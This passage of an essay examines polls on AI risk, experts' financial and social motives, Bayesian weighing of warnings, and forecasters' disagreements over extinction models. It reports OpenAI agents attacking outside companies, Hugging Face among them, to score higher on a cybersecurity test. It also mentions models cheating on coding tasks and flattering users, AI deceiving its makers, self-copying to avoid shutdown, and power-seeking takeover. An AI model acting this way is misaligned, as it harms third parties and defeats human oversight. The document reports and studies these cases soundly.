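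Each of these surveys had only about 300 participants from an online panel, and the Observatory warns against reading much into the 34% by itself. But the rise since December is larger than chance would usually produce. When YouGov instead let Americans choose up to three causes from a list of suggestions in August 2025, 16% chose robots or AI.

People can expect AI to cause human extinction without treating it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% put AI in their top two. Rounding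 makes these figures approximate, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been barely more likely than others to prioritize AI. The "don't care" in the headline is an overstatement, since a voter can care about AI and still put rent and health care first.

How salient an issue appears in a poll depends heavily on how many issues people may choose. Navigator Research asked for one issue in its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. People could name several issues in an AP-NORC poll reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

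| Who answered in 2026 | What they chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likely voters in contested districts, May (Navigator Research) | One top priority for Congress | 1% |
| Registered voters, May–June (The Argument) | Their top two issues | 6% |
| Congressional staff, April (Punchbowl News) | Voters' top three issues, including data centers with AI | 6% |
| Adults, October (AP-NORC) | Several issues important to their vote | 35% |

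Even in the October poll, AI was well behind the economy, which 85% named. It is much easier to get people to agree that an issue is important than to make it a priority. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said guardrails on AI were important, EconoTimes reports.

As with extinction, people can expect AI to cause job losses without feeling threatened by them. In a YouGov survey in the spring of 2026, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. A campaign about jobs may therefore run into some of the same difficulty as one about extinction. Even fewer people act, as the few signatures in Battiston and colleagues' experiment showed.

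### Choosing a frame

Campaigners who believe in extinction risk have little reason to keep quiet for fear of making the public indifferent to bias or job losses. Campaigners who work on present harms may still have good grounds to object when a funder or ministry moves money away from that work. The experiments on the public neither support nor refute this objection, so it should rest on evidence about funding.

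For a campaign that wants Americans' support for AI rules, jobs and children seem to be better opening subjects than extinction, though the evidence comes from what people said would persuade them. But if the campaign's real concern is extinction, anger about chatbots and children may produce age limits, which do nothing to stop a powerful system from escaping control, and supporters may feel misled if they learn that the campaign had another purpose. A message's persuasiveness is also not evidence of how large the danger is.

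A journalist reporting a poll should say whether people chose from a list and how many answers they could give. "A quarter of voters expect extinction" and "almost nobody votes on AI" can both accurately describe the same survey, but either is misleading alone. Editors also face a trade-off between covering extinction and covering present harms, even if the public may be able to attend to both, because a front page has room for only a few stories.

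A campaign with a large mailing list could test some of this itself. It could send a random third of its members an appeal about jobs, another third an appeal about extinction, and the rest an appeal that mentions neither, all linking to the same petition, and then count signatures. A month later it could offer everyone a petition about biased hiring software. If members who had received the extinction appeal signed the second petition less often than the other members, that would be evidence that the appeal had distracted them. Ratings on a scale cannot provide this evidence because they don't measure what people do.

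## Weighing claims by experts who have something at stake

Most people who know enough about AI to judge its dangers have an income, friendships or a reputation that depends on their judgement. A reader who ignores this will trust some of them too much, but one who dismisses everyone with a stake will have hardly anyone left to learn from.

### The motives alleged on each side

People who distrust AI developers usually point first to their pay. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a researcher who thinks the technology could kill everyone but expects a rival to build it anyway. Joining a leading company would barely change the odds of disaster, and it would bring a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps fame. They think people make too much of this explanation. In their view, optimism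 about untested solutions matters more, as does a working culture in which people calmly quote chances of catastrophe that no bridge engineer would accept.

Owning equity in their company can also keep employees quiet. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Hope is another possible motive. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. Someone with that history has a reason besides money to want AI to speed up medicine.

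People who warn of extinction draw salaries too, some of them from organisations funded by worried donors. They may also feel loyal to their group. As Karpf (2026) notes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a social and intellectual movement devoted to clear thinking. A member who decided that the danger was small might lose friends as well as a job. Anyone who has predicted catastrophe for twenty years also has a reputation to protect. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of declaring each new piece of evidence compatible with their theory after the fact. People might do that to protect their reputation, or because their theory really is compatible with the evidence.

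Critics in universities and the arts have livelihoods to protect. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, faculty and students at Boston University, argue that AI threatens the income of writers, illustrators and translators, and the status of everyone valued for scarce intellectual skills. Condemning AI can also signal moral seriousness to one's peers. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. In their view, these motives often lead critics to make claims that are accurate but incomplete, as when they complain that chatbots spread disinformation without considering whether people's other sources are worse.

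Kumar and colleagues do not think any of this refutes the critics, who are also experts on the institutions they say AI is damaging. Most of their essay deals with the arguments themselves. On the environment, for example, they report wide agreement that a text query uses roughly 0.3 to 3 watt-hours of electricity, but they disagree with the critics about what to compare that with, a dispute readers can follow without knowing what either side earns.

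### The exchange over "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which works to make AI more capable. They wrote their essay in November 2025 in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book argues that AI trained by anything like present methods will have alien goals and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough.

Barnett and colleagues object that the book relies on parables and offers almost no evidence from existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list some in an online appendix, including a chatbot that praised Hitler, models that cheated on coding tasks and one that flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues see these as human failings, and therefore as evidence against the idea of alien goals. They also reject the book's analogy with evolution. Natural selection can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, whereas training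 adjusts every part of an AI system directly, so they expect the result to be easier to predict. They also see no reason why engineers would get only one chance, since they expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, with developers able to correct faults along the way.

Their main complaint is that no observation could count against the theory. If friendly behaviour might always be a pretence, it is never evidence of friendliness. By that reasoning, they write, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

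In an online discussion of the essay, one reader brought up the company. The reader disliked accusations of motivated reasoning in general but made an exception for extreme cases, and put firms that speed up AI in the same class as tobacco companies. Another reader replied that the same logic applies to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. That reader said MIRI paid them $600,000 and $235,000 a year respectively, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low.

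The pay figures are about right. MIRI's tax filing for 2024 lists $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares, according to Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* and *Nate Soares*. Yudkowsky's high pay is recent. He received $573,477 in 2023, but the nine earlier filings that Civic Intelligence lists for him average about $138,000. He was warning about AI long before 2023, so the large salary cannot have produced his belief, though it could make the belief harder to give up.

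Other readers thought the comparison with Mechanize was lopsided. A safety researcher at OpenAI can start on more than $300,000 plus equity, and Soares, a former software engineer at Google and Microsoft, could go back to industry. The founders of a successful AI company might become billionaires. This argument rightly focuses on how much a person would lose by changing their mind. If someone earning $600,000 a year could earn $500,000 elsewhere after recanting, their financial stake is $100,000 a year. But the reader who had brought up MIRI pointed out that if money stops mattering above some comfortable level, it is hard to explain why anyone suspects the heads of AI companies, who passed that level long ago.

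MIRI's accounts can be used to argue both for and against a financial motive for its warnings of extinction. It took in $1.53 million in 2024 and spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The warnings were evidently not profitable that year, but an organisation that is spending its reserves has more need to persuade donors.

Both sides then gave evidence about when their views had formed or changed. One of the essay's authors conceded that he stood to gain far more from his views than Yudkowsky did, but said he had publicly argued against AI pauses since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He thought friends and colleagues influence people's views more than money does. Yudkowsky said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's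 mission twice. In 2001 he moved it from building AI to making AI safe, and in the early 2020s from technical research to public warnings.

Another reader gave the best reply to all such defences, which is that they answer a charge of lying but not one of motivated reasoning, because people will give up a lot to keep believing a flattering story about themselves.

By this point the discussion was mostly no longer about the essay. Anyone with the relevant knowledge can examine whether training resembles evolution, and the answer doesn't depend on what Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu own. Their stake is a reason to look for evidence they left out, and to give little weight to any claim that rests only on their word.

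### When a motive is evidence

Motives matter most when a reader has to take someone's word. Suppose an AI company has built a new system and announces either that it is safe or that it is dangerous. The company would like it to be safe. If the system is safe, there is a 98% chance that the company says so. If it is dangerous, there is still a 60% chance that the company calls it safe, perhaps sincerely. The Bayes factor of the reassurance is the ratio of the two:

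0.98 ÷ 0.60 = 1.6

A neutral expert also makes mistakes, but they are less lopsided. If they say "safe" 90% of the time when a system is safe and 20% of the time when it is not, hearing "safe" from them multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 4.5.

A warning from the company is much stronger evidence. The company issues one 40% of the time if the system is dangerous and 2% if it is safe, so the factor is 0.40 ÷ 0.02, or 20. The last column of the table shows what a reader who began at 50% would believe after hearing each statement.

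| Statement | Chance of hearing it if safe | If dangerous | Bayes factor | Reader's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company says "safe" | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 62% safe |
| Neutral expert says "safe" | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% safe |
| Neutral expert warns | 10% | 80% | 8 | 89% dangerous |
| Company warns, at a cost to itself | 2% | 40% | 20 | 95% dangerous |
| Company warns, and warnings pay | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 62% dangerous |

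So a claim that goes against the speaker's interest can be stronger evidence than the same claim from a neutral party. The last row shows how fragile this advantage is. If warnings attract investors or win favourable laws, the company will often issue them even when its system is safe, and the factor falls from 20 to 1.6.

Even a small chance that an expert gains from giving warnings can make a warning much weaker evidence of danger. If a reader puts that chance at one in ten, the probability of hearing a warning is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44 if the system is dangerous, and 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.068 if it is safe. The ratio between them is about 6.5, lower than for a neutral expert. If the chance is one in four, the ratio is 3.6.

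All these probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but they show that an argument about motives should focus on how likely someone would be to make a claim if it were true and if it were false. Someone who says "of course the company would say that" is claiming that the company would have said the same thing either way, and evidence can count for or against that. The calculation is the same for a liar and for a sincere person with a bias, because it uses only those two probabilities.

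### Whether warnings are marketing

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) makes a milder version of this marketing claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: the danger may be real and the speaker sincere, but the warning still advertises the technology's power at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public. Others suspect that the companies want regulation that would shut out rivals, a charge made in *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about Amodei.

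Serazio's version is almost impossible to refute because it takes no position on what the speaker believes or whether the danger exists. But it is the version that matters for the calculation, which depends on whether warnings benefit the speaker, not on whether anyone intended them to.

There is little evidence that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies win customers. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, people who read about catastrophic risks came to think less well of AI and of its safety testing, an effect that advertisers would want to avoid. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and empowerment. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, some of the companies' advertising would presumably use it. Investors may respond differently, because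 a technology that frightens the public can still look profitable, but neither the experiment nor the commercials show how they respond.

Alexander offers three replies to the marketing claim, and they are not equally strong.

People with nothing to sell are also worried about AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. Concern for share prices is therefore not needed to explain the belief. The survey would be a better test if it compared company staff with academics directly, and if worried researchers were more likely to respond, it overstates how common the worry is.

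He also shows that the heads of AI companies held these views before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017 he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate, which is close to what he proposed nine years later. The coming share sale therefore did not create his belief, though it might affect how forcefully he expresses it. Early warnings could also benefit the people who gave them. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around 2015 an executive could win attention, and tens of millions of dollars, by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. Anyone who added that nobody should build it mostly got puzzled looks.

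Alexander's best evidence comes from people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably forfeiting millions of dollars in equity, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Neither was likely trying to raise a share price he would no longer benefit from. Leaving can bring fame and a new career, but most of those who left probably did not come out ahead financially.

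A warning that goes against the speaker's own interests is good evidence that the speaker believes it, but not that the belief is correct. Karpf rejects the idea that the warnings are merely hype, and says that the insiders' conviction is still no reason for anyone else to share it. Suppose the question is so hard that experts become convinced of the danger 40% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not. Then even perfect proof of an expert's sincerity gives a Bayes factor of only 2 in favor of the danger being real.

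### The September 2026 calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, attacked outside companies without being asked to, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause training its models and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary.

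On 12 September Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. He said that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those at OpenAI could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access whatever others did. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

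Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety, using the warning to attack the people who had issued it.

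People who see the calls as collusion have a case, because a sincere safety agreement and a cartel have much the same structure. A company that fears a disaster wants everyone to slow down but would lose its position if it slowed down alone, just as a cartel member would lose sales by holding back alone. Either would therefore offer to slow down if its rivals did. Lawfare quotes a market leader that expected to slow or pause if other developers verifiably did the same, but we can't tell from such an offer whether the company's motive is safety or collusion.

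Openness is some evidence against collusion. Amodei published his proposal, acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver. Altman, however, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The new evidence from the summer is also an obvious innocent explanation for the calls, but the security breach and the preparations for selling shares came in the same few months, which makes that explanation hard to separate from a financial motive.

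The things a company does alone, at some expense, are more informative. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf thinks the proposals all favour Anthropic because they would require rivals to adopt testing that it already does. He also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. If they earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people invested in it.

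In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Others can check that the evaluators are there, but the sacrifices are harder to judge because outsiders cannot see what the company would have earned otherwise. The calls for pacing did have some negative consequences. They led to a lawsuit within a week, and President Trump, whose government Amodei needed for his waiver, has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

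The calls seem to fall somewhere between a warning against the speakers' own interests and a sales pitch, so their Bayes factor should be well below 20. An employee's resignation that forfeits equity is better evidence of conviction than the calls are. A published account of what the agents did at Hugging Face is better evidence of danger than either the calls or a resignation.

### Accusing people of bias, and keeping quiet about it

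Many people on both sides dislike arguing from motive, because an accusation of motive can fit any conclusion. When Amodei said in September that AI was dangerous, critics called it advertising, an attempt to shut out competitors, or a cartel. If he had said it was safe, they could have replied that he was protecting his sales. Their explanations also conflict, since an advertisement should please customers and the plaintiffs in the lawsuit claim that customers lose. People can make the same kind of accusation against anyone, such as that a safety researcher exaggerates the risk to keep a salary or that a developer plays it down to keep equity. Accusing only one side may also make the dispute more entrenched and people less willing to listen.

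But saying nothing about motives also misleads people. In the earlier example, a reader who mistook the company for a neutral expert would apply a factor of 4.5 to its reassurance and end up 82% confident that the system was safe. A reader who knew about the company's interest would be 62% confident. Some people who fear extinction therefore suggest that anyone who mentions an opponent's motives should also mention their own, including group loyalty and the wish to be proved right.

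A critic can meet the objection by saying in advance what would count against the accusation. Someone who thinks Anthropic's warnings are marketing could predict that they will fade once the shares are sold, or that the company will oppose any rule that costs it more than its rivals. Someone who thinks MIRI's warnings depend on donations could look at what it said in years when money was plentiful. An accusation that fits every outcome is no better than the theory Barnett and colleagues complain about. Even a successful accusation leaves much of the argument unresolved, because people with no stake could still disagree about whether engineers will be able to correct a dangerous system's faults in time.

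## Finding the premises on which experts disagree

Before attributing a disagreement to motives, it helps to write out both arguments and find the first premise on which they differ. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) do this for two computer scientists who appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. Yann LeCun called it implausible that AI would suddenly become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. Roman Yampolskiy thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would probably be catastrophic. Their disagreement about whether safety measures would keep up with AI's abilities followed from one about an earlier premise. LeCun said engineers can control an AI system's behaviour through its design, while Yampolskiy said nobody can control a superintelligence.

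Finding that premise makes an accusation of bias easier to check. A critic who thinks LeCun is defending his field can examine his evidence that AI can be made controllable by design, without judging everything he has said about AI. The type of premise also suggests what might settle the dispute. People can check a disputed fact, research a disputed cause, or define a word they use differently. If they want different things, neither side has necessarily made a mistake, and they may have to bargain.

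### Arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast

Fridman's interviews usually last two to three hours, so guests have time to give their reasons. Truong and colleagues collected 463 transcripts up to April 2025 and used three language models to break down the arguments.

1. One model divided each transcript by topic. The other two separately summarised what the guest had said about AI's risks and effects, and the first model merged their summaries.
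2. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and added any unstated premise that the argument needed.
3. They labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, looked for conflicting premises, and picked the conflict that did not depend on an earlier one.

The paper's summary lists four kinds of premise: definitional, factual, causal and moral. The analysis uses five, because it separates forecasts from facts about the present. On extinction risk, the models found 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gives 1,118 pairs, of which 1,072 contained a real disagreement.

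| Kind of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of first disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Slow progress gives people time to develop safety measures | 28% | 37% |
| Forecast | Advanced AI systems will deceive their makers | 15% | 27% |
| Factual | Current AI systems already show unintended behaviour | 38% | 19% |
| Definitional | A claim that nobody can test is speculation | 4% | 17% |
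| Moral | The destruction of humanity is bad | 15% | 1% |

Disagreements began with causal premises, forecasts and definitions more often than expected given how common those premises are, and almost never with moral premises. On jobs, 23 of 39 disagreements began with a causal premise and none with a moral one. Truong and colleagues trace most of the dispute over extinction to whether AI is something engineers design or something whose behaviour emerges in ways they cannot foresee. The dispute over jobs is mostly about whether earlier technologies, which destroyed some jobs and created others, are still a good guide.

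A revision dated September 2026 covers 1,943 conclusions and allows a disagreement to have more than one starting point. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky first disagree about whether the argument for extinction can be tested at all and whether it contradicts itself. Their forecasts diverge later in the chain of reasoning.

The revision also shows that values sometimes contribute to disagreements. Sam Altman and Ray Dalio both expected automation to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether the labour market would correct itself, and also about what society owes to people harmed by a change that is good on average. In a new set of comparisons about AI and human relationships, Eugenia Kuyda, who makes a companion chatbot, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. In his own interview, the neuroscientist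 Andrew Huberman did not contest such figures but thought human company was preferable.

The exact percentages may be unreliable because they are based on few conclusions. Those for extinction come from only 69 conclusions, each used in many pairs. One pessimistic conclusion can appear in 26 pairs, so a single guest with an unusual argument can affect many results. The significance test nevertheless treats the pairs as independent. The 39 disagreements about jobs come from just 13 conclusions.

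The models may also have missed disagreements about values. Speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. For Yampolskiy, they added that the destruction of humanity is bad, which hardly anyone disputes. If a guest never raised the harder question of how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to cure diseases sooner, the models would probably not have supplied a premise about it. Koçak and Puranam had found in earlier work that language models attribute too many conflicts to causal beliefs.

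Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments for the revision. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models can list premises, but the reviewers did not check where pairs of arguments diverged. For arguments about extinction, the two models that first looked for conflicts agreed on which premises were in conflict only about 60% of the time. The labels are also debatable. For example, the paper classes the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy as factual, although it is largely about systems that do not exist yet.

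Podcast guests are also not typical experts. About 88% of those who discussed AI risk were men, and more than 60% were academics or technology executives. Someone speaking in public may not admit to accepting a danger for the sake of money. Dalio appeared more than 300 episodes before Altman, so he was not answering Altman's argument and might have changed his own by the time Altman spoke. The method is useful for suggesting which premise two people dispute, but it cannot show why either of them accepts or rejects it, and Truong and colleagues do not claim that it can.

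### What divided sceptical and concerned forecasters

In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, specialists and general forecasters disagreed widely about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts to examine each other's reasons. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The participants read background material, discussed it online and by video, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

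| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (before) | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same question (after) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

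The groups agreed that AI would become very capable this century, and differed only modestly about the next thousand years. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant way, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a digest of a Vox article, adds a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. If one person thinks predictions of an unprecedented disaster need strong evidence and another thinks the builders of a powerful new technology must show that it is safe, they will draw very different conclusions from the same thin evidence.

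Few events in the near future seemed likely to bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. The participants' answers implied that settling this question would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

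These results don't show that either side was stubborn. By the end, the concerned group's odds of catastrophe were 1 to 4 and the sceptics' were about 1 to 832. A sceptic would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 200 to reach the concerned group's estimate, and two months of arguing over mostly familiar material is unlikely to provide it. Little's proof implies that we can't tell from the remaining gap whether either group has a motive.

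The exchange makes it less likely that the two sides disagree because they do not know each other's arguments. The sceptics also gave serious harm from AI a 30% chance over the next thousand years, which is evidence against the idea that they cannot face the thought of an AI disaster. But someone who wanted to avoid worrying might also prefer to believe that a disaster would come centuries after their own death. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it does not show how opinion divides among experts in general.

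According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 check of some of the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts found that both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI then achieved. This weakens any case for scepticism that depends on slow progress, but it has less bearing on whether capable AI will have dangerous goals or whether society will cope. Because both groups erred in the same direction, a motive that only the sceptics had is a poor explanation for the error.

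### Conditions for disaster and conditions for success

Experts can also reach different estimates because they set out the problem differently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists six conditions for one kind of disaster by 2070 and multiplies their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. The result was about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

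The forecaster Eli Lifland gave his own probabilities for the same conditions in *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Condition | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan, understands power and excels at important tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to use | 40% | 75% |
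| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 30% |

Lifland's result is six times as high, although the two agree on the first and last conditions and differ by only ten points on the second. They disagree much more about how hard it is to make such AI safe and whether its power-seeking would extend to taking control from humanity, and these two disagreements help explain why Lifland is so much more worried.

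In 2022 Soares listed things that must go right for humanity to survive, and put the chance of disaster within our lifetimes above 90%. In his account, a workable plan for using AI to protect the world must exist, and a leading organisation must adopt it and have enough time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation must tell real solutions from false ones, notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, because all its conditions must hold for disaster to happen, and Soares's as disjunctive, because any one of several failures could cause disaster.

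The choice of list can work as a frame. Suppose someone has only a vague feeling that each step is a little more likely than not, and gives six conditions 60% each. Multiplying them gives

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 4.7%

The same middling answers imply a 4.7% chance of disaster if the person was given a list of conditions for disaster, but a 95.3% chance if the list was of conditions for survival. In the second case, 4.7% is the chance of survival.

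Even a finished estimate can be described in two ways. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that it will not happen, and thought this "an awful lot of confidence". The two descriptions are equivalence frames, like lives saved and deaths in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The two lists of conditions are not equivalence frames, because they draw attention to different events.

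However, the form of the argument does not explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, because Soares also reaches a high figure from a list of conditions for disaster. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) called 5% "much too low" while discussing Carlsmith's own conditions. He estimated a probability of roughly 85% that such AI would be possible by 2070, 95% that making it safe would be much harder, and 95% that catastrophe would follow in that case. Multiplied together, these give about 77%.

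### Errors that both forms invite

Multiplying the probabilities of several conditions can give a badly wrong answer when the conditions depend on one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity is competent at handling AI. If it is, it has a 90% chance of meeting each of six conditions for survival, and if it isn't, a 30% chance. Each condition then has a 60% chance overall. The chance of meeting all six is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, or 27%, whereas multiplying the six overall chances gives 4.7%.

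The remedy is to estimate the probability of each condition assuming that the earlier ones have been met. Meeting the first would be a sign of competence, so the second should get a probability of 75%, the third 84%, and the last about 90%. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to be conditional in this way. But a person who considers the conditions one at a time may forget to adjust, which makes disaster look too unlikely in Carlsmith's argument and survival too unlikely in Soares's. Soares acknowledged that the chance of survival was higher than the product of the separate chances, but he remained pessimistic because he thought humanity's general competence was low, citing the American response to Covid.

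A long list of conditions can make an estimate too low even when the conditions are all correct. Soares and Lifland have both argued that people hesitate to give very high probabilities because doing so feels overconfident. If six conditions each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but a cautious person who gives each of them 80% gets 26%. Splitting one condition into several can have the same effect, so an author can unintentionally make an outcome seem less likely by describing the way to it in more detail.

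A list of conditions can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith covers only AI systems that seek power, and would have added a percentage point or two for versions of that danger that do not fit his six conditions. Lifland's estimate rises from 30% to between 35% and 40% when he includes every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI. Soares's list can make survival look too unlikely, by treating something as necessary when humanity could survive without it. He noted that very good technical solutions might make up for poor cooperation between organisations. If humanity has a 4.7% chance of surviving by meeting six conditions, and a 30% chance of surviving by an independent route that needs none of them, its total chance is about 33%.

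Adding up the risks from different routes to disaster is difficult because blocking one route can open another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful AI to governments and other trusted parties. This could reduce some dangers but concentrate power, while spreading the technology widely could disperse power but increase those dangers. Someone who estimates each danger separately, assuming the best policy against it, may be assuming policies that cannot all be in force at once.

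### Converting one form into the other

One way to check an estimate is to rewrite it in the other form. For a list of conditions for disaster, this means working out the chance that the path to disaster ends at each step. In Carlsmith's estimate, there is a 35% chance that it ends at the first step because the technology does not arrive by 2070. The chance that the technology arrives but incentives to use it are weak is 0.65 × 0.20, or 13%. The chances of the path ending at the later steps are 31.2% because AI is not so hard to make safe, 7.3% because the systems never do enormous damage, 8.1% because the damage stops short of a permanent loss of power, and 0.3% because the loss of power is not a catastrophe. These chances add up to 94.9%, which leaves the original 5.1% chance of disaster.

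The figures are the same, but a reader may now ask whether a world in which the technology arrives in 2071 should count as safe, and whether people could use an easily controlled AI system to seize power themselves. The answers may add routes to disaster that the original list left out.

The risk implied by a list of conditions for success depends on what happens when one fails. If six conditions each have a 60% chance of being met, there is a 95.3% chance that at least one fails. The chance of disaster is that high only if every failure is fatal. If humanity survived half of the cases in which at least one condition failed, the chance of disaster would be about 48%. One reader objected that Soares's argument never stated a crucial premise, that an early AI system out of human control would succeed in defeating humanity. Soares's side had reasons for believing this, such as how quickly AI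 had overtaken people at Go, but readers can examine a premise more easily when it is on the list.

Lifland thinks people should start from the conditions for success, because a list of conditions for disaster makes them picture one AI system, or one set of systems, going wrong. Humanity has to reach a state in which nobody releases a disastrous system. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing one, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. Carlsmith agreed that this state matters, but replied that a full account of success would also have to cover misuse, disappointing outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI.

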